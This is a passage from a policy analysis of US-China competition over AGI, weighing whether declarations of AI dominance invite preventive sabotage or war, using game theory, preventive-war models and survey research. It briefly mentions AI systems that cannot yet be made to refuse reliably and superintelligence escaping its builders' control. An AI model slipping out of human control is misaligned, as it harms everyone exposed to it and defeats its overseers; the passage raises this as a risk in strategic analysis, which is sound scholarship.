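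In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tries to estimate whether mutual sabotage would work. He sees about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China expects this, he sees a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does, he sees a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen.

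American declarations would mainly affect the 70% estimate. If they made Beijing certain that it would lose its power, and the other estimates stayed the same, the chance of the hoped-for result, in which China attacks and the United States backs down, would rise from 25% to 36%. The chance of the dangerous result, in which China attacks and the United States refuses to back down, would rise in the same proportion, from about 17% to 24%. To make the hoped-for result more likely relative to the dangerous one, somebody would also have to persuade Americans that backing down was better than fighting.

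Delaney imagines China starting with cyberattacks and moving on to sabotage that is hard to trace, such as paying criminals to cut fibre-optic cables. Assassinations of researchers, missile strikes and nuclear attacks would come later, if at all. China would struggle to know when to start. Everyone can recognise a nuclear strike, but no particular computer or training run marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and the United States could add computing power in small steps, none of which seemed worth a war. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. Russia doesn't know what one of its drones would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, so it is more careful.

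Most American declarations do nothing to solve this problem. A foreign government can't tell from "Whoever wins AI, wins" which projects the speaker considers dangerous. A statement that named a particular step, such as letting AI systems improve themselves without human supervision, would at least give the two governments something to negotiate about. Delaney doubts that even this step has a clear beginning, since AI already helps with AI research and its share of the work could grow gradually.

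People who want mutual sabotage to work as a deterrent have to keep sabotage possible. Delaney suggests that they should favour remote data centres, which an enemy could damage without killing many people, and oppose the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is happening inside. They should also want China to worry more about a race to superintelligence. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories and avoid alerting the Chinese government sooner than necessary.

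### Why a threatened state might attack

The theory of preventive war explains when a state would carry out such an attack. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be some settlement that both prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows why two governments may fail to reach a settlement even if each fully knows the other's strength and intentions.

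Suppose one state is about to become much stronger. To avoid an attack now, it must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect to gain by fighting today. Even handing over everything it has may not be enough, because most of the value lies in the future, and once the state is stronger it will have reason to take back what it promised. According to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, both governments would like a guarantee of good behaviour, but both know it would become worthless once the rising state dominated. The rival may therefore attack while it still has a chance.

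In the AGI case, the United States would be the rising state, although it is already ahead. China would be the declining state, even if its economy kept growing, because its position would get worse relative to America's.

In a simplified version of Powell's condition, the thing in dispute is worth 1. Let p be the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and q its chance after the other state has risen. Let c be the cost of war, and d, between 0 and 1, the weight the declining state gives to the time after the shift in power.

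Fighting now is worth p − c. If the declining state waits, the best it can hope for is to control everything until the shift, which is worth 1 − d. After that, the stronger state will leave it only as much as it could get by fighting then, which is q − c, or nothing if that number is negative. So it attacks if:

p − c > (1 − d) + d × max(q − c, 0)

If p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and d = 0.9, waiting is worth 0.1. If war costs 0.2, fighting is worth 0.3 and the declining state attacks. If war costs 0.6, fighting is worth −0.1 and the state stays at peace. With these values, it attacks only if war costs less than 0.4. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

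A declaration works by lowering q, the declining state's chance of winning later, as that state perceives it. If war costs 0.2, a government that expects a 45% chance of winning later will wait, because waiting is worth 0.325. If it becomes convinced that its chance will fall to 5%, it attacks. It switches from waiting to attacking at about 42%. But if war costs 0.6, no value of q makes an attack worthwhile, so declarations about domination won't cause a preventive war, however strong their claims.

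Timing matters as well as power. The term 1 − d is the value of the time left before the shift. In the example with a cost of 0.2, an attack stops being worthwhile once that time is worth more than 0.3. This is why Powell stresses shifts that are both large and rapid. Declaring that AGI is two years away could therefore be more dangerous than declaring that it will bring the same degree of dominance in 30 years.

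Declaring AGI a superweapon seems more likely to provoke hacking and covert sabotage than open war, though these could lead to war. A full-scale war with a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous for the attacker, while a cyberattack might carry little risk, especially if nobody could prove who did it.

Anyone who relies on deterrence also has to choose whether to deter Chinese sabotage or an American race to AGI, because the two require opposite policies. If the United States credibly threatens severe retaliation, China is less likely to attack American data centres. But in the MAIM argument, the danger of Chinese sabotage keeps the United States from racing. Delaney therefore lists a threat of severe retaliation among the policies for people who want America to race.

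### Why attack may still be unlikely

Burdette and Demelash (2025) use similar reasoning in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework, which the think tank RAND published in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, covers how power will shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable. They apply it to three ways a preventive attack might come about.

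An attack makes sense only if leaders believe that AGI will shift power decisively and irreversibly, that the enemy would use its new power to ruin them, and that attacking would prevent this without leading to a general war, which could ruin them anyway. The last condition is hard to meet when both countries have nuclear weapons. And if AGI spread slowly through armies and economies, a country that was behind would have time to catch up and less reason to risk an attack.

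Powell's formula assumes that the stronger state will take whatever it can, so it leaves out the question of whether conflict is inevitable. Real leaders may expect better treatment from a stronger rival. Delaney points out that even if the United States could defeat China, a war might distract it from its own rapid growth, end profitable trade and leave American cities in some danger. A Chinese leader who expected Americans to make this calculation would have less reason to attack.

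Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. This makes the United States a possible attacker, since it could reach AGI first and then try to stop China from following. A state that already had AGI would know more about what the technology could do, and might expect to lose less by attacking. American declarations could therefore be dangerous even if nobody in Beijing believed them, because a future American president might believe them and attack.

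In *Import AI 430*, Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. He says most people would think it crazy not to tell leaders about powerful AI, yet the RAND findings imply that leaders who fully believe in it are the most likely to attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* suggests a different message for leaders, arguing that even a perfect intelligence would struggle to win modern wars easily. Policymakers who accepted this would have little reason to hide their work, rush to AGI or attack a rival's project.

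If Burdette and Demelash are right that attacks are unlikely, declarations are less dangerous than critics fear, but the threat of mutual sabotage is also a weaker restraint than Hendrycks and his co-authors hope. An American president who thinks a Chinese attack is unlikely has little reason to give up a project to avoid one. But deterrence could fail even if an attack is likely, because a president might badly underestimate China's willingness to attack and start the project anyway.

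If AGI depends on huge computing facilities, Burdette and Demelash would reduce the risk further by spreading data centres out, hardening them and building spares, so that destroying a few would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would also make the AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's new weapons. They aim neither to win the race nor to slow it down. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war and combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances.

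Resilience would protect the United States from a rival that panicked after a declaration, but it would also weaken the restraint MAIM depends on. If China could no longer stop an American project, Washington would have one less reason not to start it. And while the United States was still building that resilience, China might see its chance to attack disappearing.

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller considers threats and rewards as well as protection. He thinks threats of retaliation work poorly against covert attacks because the victim may not know whom to punish. Rewards, such as openness about the project or a share in the technology, avoid this problem by making peace more attractive to the rival.

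### Promising restraint

A rival's fear depends partly on what it thinks the United States would do with its advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. They think that convincing other countries of this would serve America's own interest by making a very damaging war less likely. They point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability and gave up some ability to win a nuclear war.

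The promise faces two main obstacles. Patell and Guest's "power shift problem" is that the United States would make the promise now but have to keep it when it was far more powerful. The fear of losing trade or allies might restrain it today but not once it no longer needed them. Their "type shift problem" is that intentions change. A cautious president may leave office, or may become more ambitious once domination looks possible, so even a completely sincere promise could fail.

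In their mathematical model, China can attack before the United States gains a decisive advantage, or wait and hope for good treatment. A public promise that would cost the United States its reputation if broken can work only if that loss is at least as large as the gain an aggressive government would expect from domination. Otherwise, the aggressive government makes the same promise as a peaceful one, waits until it is strong enough and breaks it. Spending money in advance to show good faith doesn't help, because the money is gone whether or not the United States later behaves well. (The wider theory of such costly signals also covers threats.)

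Patell and Guest see more promise in letting another party hold something the United States would lose if it attacked. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked China, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But losing them might matter little compared with gaining world domination, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take them back.

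Other possible safeguards include weapons that could fire only after an enemy had attacked, and AI systems that would refuse to help destroy another state. China would have to check that the restrictions were real, that nobody had removed them and that there was no unrestricted system in a secret data centre. Developers also can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Even an AI that obeyed its restrictions might invent an apparently harmless technology that the army later turned into a weapon.

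Some simpler measures would limit what a president could do alone, such as Congress demanding more say over the use of force, including covert action. Patell and Guest warn that Congress would have to write such a law carefully. A 2014 bill defined "significant conflict" as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-directed attack, which might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

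Reassurance can also serve as a declaration. If the Pentagon announced special oversight for AI-designed weapons, China might find the oversight comforting, but it would also learn that the Pentagon expected to have such weapons. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this could intensify competition or even increase the risk of preventive attack. They think the benefit of reassurance probably outweighs the danger, because expecting a new weapon is only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

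They are most hopeful when rivals are uncertain. China might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States is close to getting one, or that it would use the advantage to trample China. These doubts need not be complete. In the worked example with a war cost of 0.2, the declining state might think the rival project could fail, which would leave its own later chance of victory at 50%. It will then attack only if it puts the project's chance of success above about 26%. A modest change in that estimate, in either direction, could decide whether it attacks.

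A typical American declaration makes reassurance harder. It says that AGI will be decisive and that America will have it first. If China believes both claims, only its view of American intentions can reassure it, and that view is the most difficult thing to influence. Private diplomatic assurances are easy to make, so they can't do much by themselves. Patell and Guest think regular talks are still useful because they let each government notice when the other's intentions seem to be changing.

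Company leaders can also undo official reassurance. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials see today's companies the same way, they may take an executive's boast about military supremacy as evidence of what Washington wants, even if no official approved it.

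Hendrycks and Adam Khoja are more pessimistic about trust. Patell and Guest quote their claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [superintelligence] against them" and object that it ignores deliberate attempts to build trust. But they concede that reassurance would probably not be enough for a rival that was sure the United States wanted to trample it and would gain a decisive advantage.

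### Whether more knowledge would help

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time may be the long period before AGI arrives. Kreps and colleagues explain that governments in this period can't tell what their rivals have or intend, so they may act on mistaken fears. Faster and more open development would shorten the period of uncertainty and give everyone similar expectations. Kreps also thinks AGI itself could help governments predict events and avoid misunderstandings.

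Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, also see ways AGI might help. It could monitor arms-control agreements and perhaps let countries make binding promises. Such promises would remove the cause of preventive war in Powell's theory. But these benefits would come only with AGI, and the temptation to attack might be greatest just before it arrives.

Kreps's argument requires development to be open as well as fast. Brundage replies that fierce competition already makes companies cut corners on safety, and the collection's editors ask whether it also makes openness less likely. Even openness might not be enough. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and that existing tests of AI systems are often inaccurate. Two governments could therefore look at the same published results and each conclude that it was winning.

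Better information doesn't always prevent wars. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and they made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, they became increasingly confident that no concession they could accept would be enough, and they went to war.

If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive AGI, a frank account of what AGI can and can't do would calm a frightened rival, and Kreps's case for openness is strong. But if AGI would leave the loser of the race helpless, the weaker state would learn from the same account that it had good reason to attack, and a faster pace would give both governments less time to agree on anything else.

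## When threats provoke and when they deter

The dispute about AGI declarations resembles an older one about whether standing firm makes a rival more careful or more dangerous. The older dispute starts from the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety, such as buying weapons, putting its forces on alert or finding new allies, make other states less secure. Those states do the same, and everyone ends up more hostile and no safer. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in 1950, according to the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022). *Racing toward Tragedy?* (Liff and Ikenberry, 2014) applied the idea to China's rise and military competition in Asia ten years before "Situational Awareness".

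### Spirals and deterrence

The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out the two main positions in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In a passage that the NonZero Newsletter quotes, he wrote that states seeking the ability to defend themselves "get too much and too little". They get too much because they could use the same forces to attack, and too little because frightened neighbours arm in reply.

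The spiral model describes what happens when the rival mainly wants security. Suppose the United States expands its forces purely for defence. American leaders know that they mean no harm and assume that the rival knows it too. When the rival arms in response, American leaders see no innocent reason for it, so they conclude that the rival is planning aggression and arm further. The rival's leaders reason the same way about the United States. On this view, the way out is to reassure the rival, perhaps by making concessions or giving up the weapons it fears most.

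In the deterrence model, a rival already wants to expand and is looking for weakness. If a state gives way over something small, the rival expects it to give way over something larger. The state should therefore arm, make its threats clear and refuse even minor concessions.

In the spiral model, the rival is frightened, so concessions calm it and threats make it more dangerous. In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious, so concessions encourage it and threats may stop it. People who fear spirals usually cite 1914, and people who trust deterrence cite the 1930s. Jervis didn't think either model was right everywhere. A government has to work out which kind of rival it faces, and the most obvious evidence, that the rival is arming, fits both.

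Critics of American declarations mostly reason from the spiral model, and Aschenbrenner is closer to the deterrence model. But even if China is as ambitious as he fears, a declaration is a poor deterrent. A threat deters only if the rival can avoid the punishment by holding back. The threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe meets this condition, since a state can avoid sabotage by not starting a project. If America announces that it will build AGI first whatever China does, it offers China nothing in return for restraint. The announcement could discourage China only by convincing it that it could not win the race.

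Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explained that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AGI may meet both conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think AI could favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons. And a data centre looks the same from outside whether its users are designing vaccines or viruses.

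Glaser (2024) calls the two kinds of rival "greedy" and "insecure" in *Fear factor*, a Foreign Affairs article. The usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to strengthen one's military advantages, communicate resolve and weaken its economy and political position. He thinks dealing with an insecure state is less simple.

In earlier work, Glaser argued that arming can be rational even though it frightens the other side. If defence is hard and a state can't be sure of its rival's motives, restraint may leave it too exposed. The resulting arms race is unfortunate, but neither government has made a mistake. Arming is a mistake when a less threatening policy would have protected the state as well, or when its leaders have misjudged the rival or given in to people who profit from weapons.

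By this standard, an American government that believed China was building AGI might have good reason to build more data centres, and even better reason to protect the ones it had. Declaring AGI a superweapon is harder to justify, because it can frighten China without protecting anyone. Even an official who needs Congress to pay for protection could explain the danger without promising American dominance.

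### A game with two prizes

A simple game shows when a rival's fears matter. It uses the prisoner's dilemma payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, except that the reward for racing alone has two possible values.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Government holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **Government races** | 4 or 2.5 | 2 |

A reward of 4 means the government thinks reaching AGI alone is better than mutual restraint. A reward of 2.5 means it thinks racing is so dangerous that it would rather nobody raced.

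Let p be the government's own estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back pays 3 with probability p and nothing otherwise, which is worth 3p on average. Racing for a prize of 4 is worth:

4p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 2p

Racing has a higher expected payoff than holding back, which yields 3p, whatever the probability p that the rival holds back. Even a government that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back, so reassuring it about its rival would not change its choice. A threat could still work if the punishment reduced the payoff from racing by more than 2, because holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did.

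If racing alone pays only 2.5, racing is worth:

2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Holding back is better when 3p is greater than 2 + 0.5p, which is true when p is greater than 0.8. The government will hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do so.

The 80% comes from invented payoffs and isn't an estimate about Beijing. Other payoffs can change the threshold greatly. In this game, a suspicion of just over 20% is enough to start a race, while in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma it takes about 89%. Real governments also choose how fast to go, and Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations treat competition as a matter of degree. Still, the game separates two effects of a declaration that people often treat as one.

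One is loss of trust. Suppose China sees a prize of 2.5 and thinks the United States is 90% likely to hold back. Restraint is worth 2.7 to China and racing 2.45, so it holds back. If an American speech lowers its estimate to 70%, restraint is worth 2.1 and racing 2.35, so China races even though it still values the prize at 2.5. If American leaders notice the change, they have to lower their own estimate of Chinese restraint, and they may race too, even though both governments initially preferred restraint.

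The speech can also raise the prize China expects from racing alone. If it persuades China that this prize is worth 4, China will race however much it trusts the United States. A smaller increase, to 2.8, would raise the trust China needs from 80% to about 91%, so a government that was 85% confident would switch from restraint to racing.

The 2025 AI Action Plan opens by saying that America is in a race for dominance. This mainly affects trust, because it describes what America is doing. "Whoever wins AI, wins" is mainly about the prize. "Situational Awareness" contains both messages.

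The difference matters because the remedies differ. Inspections or a change of American policy could restore trust, but only evidence about AGI could reduce a prize of 4. A government doesn't need to be greedy to put the prize at 4, because if AGI is decisive, coming second would endanger even a state that wants only security.

### What a warning about control could do

A declaration could also make racing less attractive. If American leaders convinced China that racing would probably produce a machine nobody could control, the payoff from racing alone might fall from 2.5 to 1.5. China would then hold back if it thought American restraint was more than 57% likely. If the warning also reduced the payoff from mutual racing from 2 to 1, because two reckless projects are more dangerous than one careful one, the threshold would fall to 40%.

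But a machine that escaped American control would endanger China even if China had stayed out of the race. Holding back while the United States raced might then be worth −1 instead of 0, and the threshold would go back up to 57%. This is the strongest point in an objection that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider. If the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever one does, so joining the race adds little risk and may prevent domination.

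Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the payoff from mutual racing in their own table to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They then lower the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3, because AGI might give a decisive advantage only to a state far ahead of its rivals, and rivals could steal its models or sabotage its data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

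That is true only in a narrow sense. With these numbers, racing alone and mutual restraint both have a payoff of 3, but racing is better if the rival races, so even a tiny doubt about the rival's restraint makes racing the better choice. Their argument works only if the payoff from racing alone is below 3. They could defend a lower number, since they suggest in a footnote that outcomes such as human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

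A warning has to be credible to have this effect. If the United States tells China that AGI is too dangerous to build while building it as fast as possible, China may suspect that the warning is a trick to slow it down. A listener might also focus only on how powerful AGI would be and decide that competent engineers could control it. Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, warn that officials might accept even a "double-digit risk of losing control" if they thought the alternative was falling behind.

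Rendall and colleagues point out that no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a selfish reason to share methods for keeping AI safe. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Sharing safety research would support a warning about loss of control better than repeating the warning would, and neither government would need to trust the other much.

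### How trust grows

The political scientist Andrew Kydd has used games like this one to study how states that want security come to trust each other. He defines trust as the belief that the other side prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage. A state can show that it has this preference by making a gesture that a greedy state would find too risky. If the other side reciprocates, both can take a larger step. His main example is the end of the Cold War, when Mikhail Gorbachev's arms cuts and military withdrawals gradually persuaded Western governments that Soviet aims had changed.

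Kydd's theory is more hopeful than Mearsheimer's, in which a state can never learn enough about a rival's intentions to relax. Researchers had volunteers play Kydd's game in a laboratory and found some support for both theories. The volunteers responded to reassurance broadly as Kydd predicted, but they cooperated much less often than they should have, and success depended heavily on how much trust they had at the start. A declaration that reduces trust early could therefore make later reassurance less effective.

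### Seeing through the rival's eyes

One common proposal for escaping a spiral is to ask each side to imagine how its actions look to the other. Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in a 2024 article in World Politics. They ran parallel survey experiments on members of the public in China and the United States, prompted some participants to take the other country's perspective, and compared the policies participants preferred.

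People in both countries showed signs of the thinking behind the security dilemma, in which each side sees its own actions as defensive and doesn't recognize how they look from abroad. According to Kertzer's summary of the study, the pattern was especially pronounced among Chinese participants. The summary on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page reports the pattern in both publics but mentions no difference between them, so the difference deserves less weight than the shared result.

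Taking the other side's perspective changed people's preferences, but often towards escalation. The researchers concluded that it can backfire when people feel their identity or goals are under threat. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, says the result depended on what people already believed about the adversary. Someone who expects to find a frightened government may become more conciliatory, while someone who expects a hostile one imagines its plans more vividly and wants to prepare. An American official who thinks hard about how a declaration sounds in Beijing might tone it down, or might ask for a bigger budget after concluding that China is now bound to race.

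Quek and Mark Bell then looked for other ways to reduce this kind of thinking. In matching surveys in both countries, run in early 2020 and again in mid-2023, they prompted participants to consider the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the countries' economic ties, nuclear weapons, or how each side's actions frighten the other. Theorists expect all four to ease the security dilemma, but none easily reduced people's sense of threat. This suggests that explaining the dilemma may not be enough to escape it.

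None of these participants was reacting to AGI, and members of the public don't set policy. Their reactions may still be a reasonable guide to those of policymakers. Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental results from political elites and ordinary people, and found that political scientists had exaggerated the differences between the two groups. He and his colleagues also found that groups are as prone as individuals to several biases that make people more hawkish, so a committee won't necessarily correct a frightened leader.

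Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Caleb Pomeroy argue that the deterrence model is the intuitive one and that careful thought tends to favour diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment that put people under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts by American foreign policy officials. If they are right, a leader who hears an alarming claim about AGI during a crisis, with little time to think, is likely to try threats first, whether or not threats would restrain the rival.

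Threats can also make it harder for a rival to give way. In a survey experiment in China in 2015, Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston asked how leaders could make concessions in a territorial dispute without losing public support. Most explanations for backing down, such as the harm conflict would do to China's development, raised approval of the leader. Backing down under American military threats lowered it, especially among nationalists and hawks. A Chinese leader who privately wanted limits on AI might similarly find them harder to accept after an American president had publicly promised to win.

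People may also guess wrongly about what frightens others. Landau-Wells divided 839 Americans into two groups. One group explained why climate change or illegal immigration seemed dangerous to them, and the other tried to guess why worried people felt that way. Only guessers who also thought the issue was dangerous did better than chance. Thinking about the worried people's emotions first didn't help. These are domestic issues, but the difficulty probably carries over to foreign ones. An American who can't imagine the United States as a threat will struggle to work out why China feels threatened.

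Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a study for the US Army War College, reviews research on how Americans and East Asians judge other people. On average, Americans are quicker to explain ambiguous behaviour by a person's character, while East Asians consider a wider range of explanations. American officials may therefore be too quick to see ambition in a Chinese programme that is a response to circumstances. In one experiment, students moved objects on a grid following instructions from a partner who could see only some of the objects. 65% of the American students misunderstood an instruction or had to ask about it at least once, compared with only one Chinese student. But a similar test found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults, and moving objects on a grid is very different from judging a nuclear power.

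Competition makes accurate judgment both more valuable and more difficult, which Abbe calls a paradox. She describes a large set of negotiation studies in which taking the other side's perspective helped the person who did it, but helped both sides only when they saw the task as collaborative. This suggests that the word "race" could itself do harm, because it implies that the two sides are not collaborating.

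Some of the evidence is encouraging. Baker (2019) argues in *The Empathic Foundations of Security Dilemma De-escalation* that empathy among key American officials helped reduce tension with Iran. Those officials had years of contact with their counterparts, which a survey prompt can't reproduce. In experiments described in the JOP Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, imagining another country's viewpoint could make Americans more willing to cooperate, though Landau-Wells reports that the effect was limited to people with particular party loyalties.

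### Telling fear from ambition

A state learns most about a rival's motives by holding back and seeing how the rival responds. An insecure rival should slow down too, while an ambitious one should try to get ahead. The test works only if the rival can see the restraint. A country that dismantles missiles can invite inspectors to watch, but one that postpones training an AI model leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph. Abbe reports that after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, American leaders noted that each side read too much into the other's actions and too little into its restraint. AI would make that habit worse, because new models and data centres attract attention and a decision not to build usually doesn't.

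The limits a rival will accept are also some evidence of its motives. A government that only wanted safety should welcome a verified agreement that stopped both sides from gaining a decisive advantage, while one that wanted that advantage for itself should refuse or cheat. But a frightened government might refuse too, because verification could expose its best algorithms or show its enemies which data centres to attack.

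Analysts can look for clues to a state's intentions in its conventional military purchases. Coastal guns and bomb shelters suggest that it fears attack, while landing craft suggest that it plans to invade. An AI model that finds software flaws can help its owner repair them or attack someone else, and the owner can switch between these uses without building anything. The amount of computing power a state has is also weak evidence of its intentions, because nobody knows how much it would need to be safe from a rival's AGI.

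Secrecy is just as ambiguous. If China started hiding its AI laboratories, it might be planning a surprise or trying to protect them from sabotage. Rendall and colleagues observe, though, that AI does not yet show the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

Safety research might reveal more about a government's intentions. A government that spends heavily on controlling AI and delays useful systems when they fail tests is giving up speed, which a state determined to win above all else would be reluctant to do. But a conqueror would also want reliable control, so the delays are better evidence of restraint than the spending. The delays are harder for outsiders to see, though, and a foreign analyst may not be able to tell a cautious pause from a shortage of chips.

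All these tests work best while the rival still doubts that AGI will be decisive. Once its leaders are convinced that it will be, a frightened government has the same reasons as an ambitious one to keep racing when the other side pauses, to reject limits and to hide its work. If American declarations help convince them, the United States will find it harder to tell whether the rival is frightened or ambitious.

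## Whether states react to words or to costly actions

American declarations can influence Chinese leaders only if those leaders take them seriously. According to a standard theory in political science, they shouldn't, because governments learn little from what a rival says and much more from actions that require the rival to give something up.

### Why talk should carry little information

Cheap talk is a statement that speakers can make without giving anything up, whether or not they mean it. Suppose Chinese analysts see a 40% chance that the American government is determined to build AGI first, and a 60% chance that it mainly wants to help American companies sell software. If the government would be 90% likely to call AI a race in either case, hearing it say so leaves the analysts' estimate at 40%.

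Now suppose Washington does something expensive, which a determined government would do 90% of the time and a commercially minded one only 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the estimate rises to 67%:

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.67

The expense matters only because it deters the commercially minded government more than the determined one. If both were equally willing to pay, the analysts would again be unable to tell them apart.

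A declaration might even suggest that the speaker is insincere, since a government with a serious plan to win has reason to keep quiet and an executive raising money has reason to talk. But a determined government also has to persuade Congress to fund its plan, so Chinese analysts can't safely dismiss such declarations as salesmanship.

### Why talk may matter anyway

Talk can reveal a conflict that the listener had not fully appreciated. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang 2019) describes the political scientist Robert Trager's argument that even a private message about clashing interests can lead a state to seek new allies, build more weapons or strike first. The state only has to conclude that it can't get what it wants from the present relationship. An American claim to "global dominance" could persuade Chinese officials that Washington will never offer them an acceptable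 arrangement, even if they doubt that AGI will deliver that dominance.

A public statement can also bind a leader if voters would punish them for going back on it. This effect is probably weak for American declarations. Nobody has defined what winning the AI race means, so voters would struggle to tell whether a president had given up. They also might not mind if a president did. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the former White House official David Edelman says that AI polls badly and that many American communities are trying to keep data centres out.

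In *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, a study of Chinese public opinion, Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue that leaders who denounce foreign provocations face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. A Chinese leader who publicly condemned an American claim to dominance might therefore find it harder to do nothing about it.

Talk can also help one side of an argument inside a foreign government, as the participant at the 2025 Shanghai meeting complained. Nobody there has to believe the declaration for this to happen, because a ministry can quote an American official to support its case even if it privately thinks the official is making a sales pitch.

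### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can make themselves believed. They can tie their hands with a public commitment, which hurts them only if they back down and voters punish them. Or they can sink costs by paying in advance for something such as moving troops. In Fearon's model, nobody bluffs with either method, and leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. Fearon was puzzled that the reasoning against bluffing in the model doesn't always hold in practice.

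In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noticed that Fearon's methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether the cost depends on the sender keeping its word. Treating these differences separately gives four kinds of cost.

| | Sender bears the cost either way | Cost depends on following through |
|---|---|---|
| **Sender has already paid** | Sunk cost: building a military base abroad | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters before a war |
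| **Sender will pay later** | Instalment cost: running the base for years | Tied hands: making a promise that voters would punish a leader for breaking |

Reducible costs are the least obvious kind. A government that builds shelters has spent money, but war would now hurt it less, so its threat to fight is easier to believe. Quek compares this to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. Most real signals mix several kinds of cost.

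A large data centre looks like a reducible cost, because a country that meant to race to AGI would need one anyway. But its owner can also recover the cost from ordinary customers, so a country with purely commercial aims would build one too. Large data centres in the United States are therefore good evidence of the country's capability but poor evidence of its intentions.

Export controls reveal more about intentions, because they make American chip companies give up sales that a purely commercial policy would have allowed. These lost sales are an instalment cost that Washington can end, as it partly did when it let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

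Quek tested the four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory, and that the threat carried a cost to X of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). Each person saw only one kind of cost, at one level. The average ratings were:

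| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk** | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| **Instalment** | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| **Tied hands** | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| **Reducible** | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A high cost made threats more believable than no cost did, although the difference for instalment costs could be due to chance. A low cost helped only when X could recover it by carrying out the threat. This fits Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve.

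Free threats still had some effect. In the sunk-cost experiment, 54% of the people who read about a free threat found it credible. Ratings in the "No cost" column range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the way Quek described a free threat changed its rating by more than the 0.85 points that a high sunk cost added. However, the participants were judging imaginary countries with no history, whereas a Chinese official has decades of American behaviour to consider.

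### What leaders and intelligence services notice

Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist then at Princeton, studied how governments judge their rivals' intentions. For a 2013 article related to her book *Knowing the Adversary*, she drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. They covered British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term.

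She tested three explanations. Governments might judge a rival by its military strength, or by costly behaviour such as invading a neighbour or signing an arms treaty. Or the signs people pay attention to might depend on their beliefs and their jobs. The third explanation fitted the evidence best.

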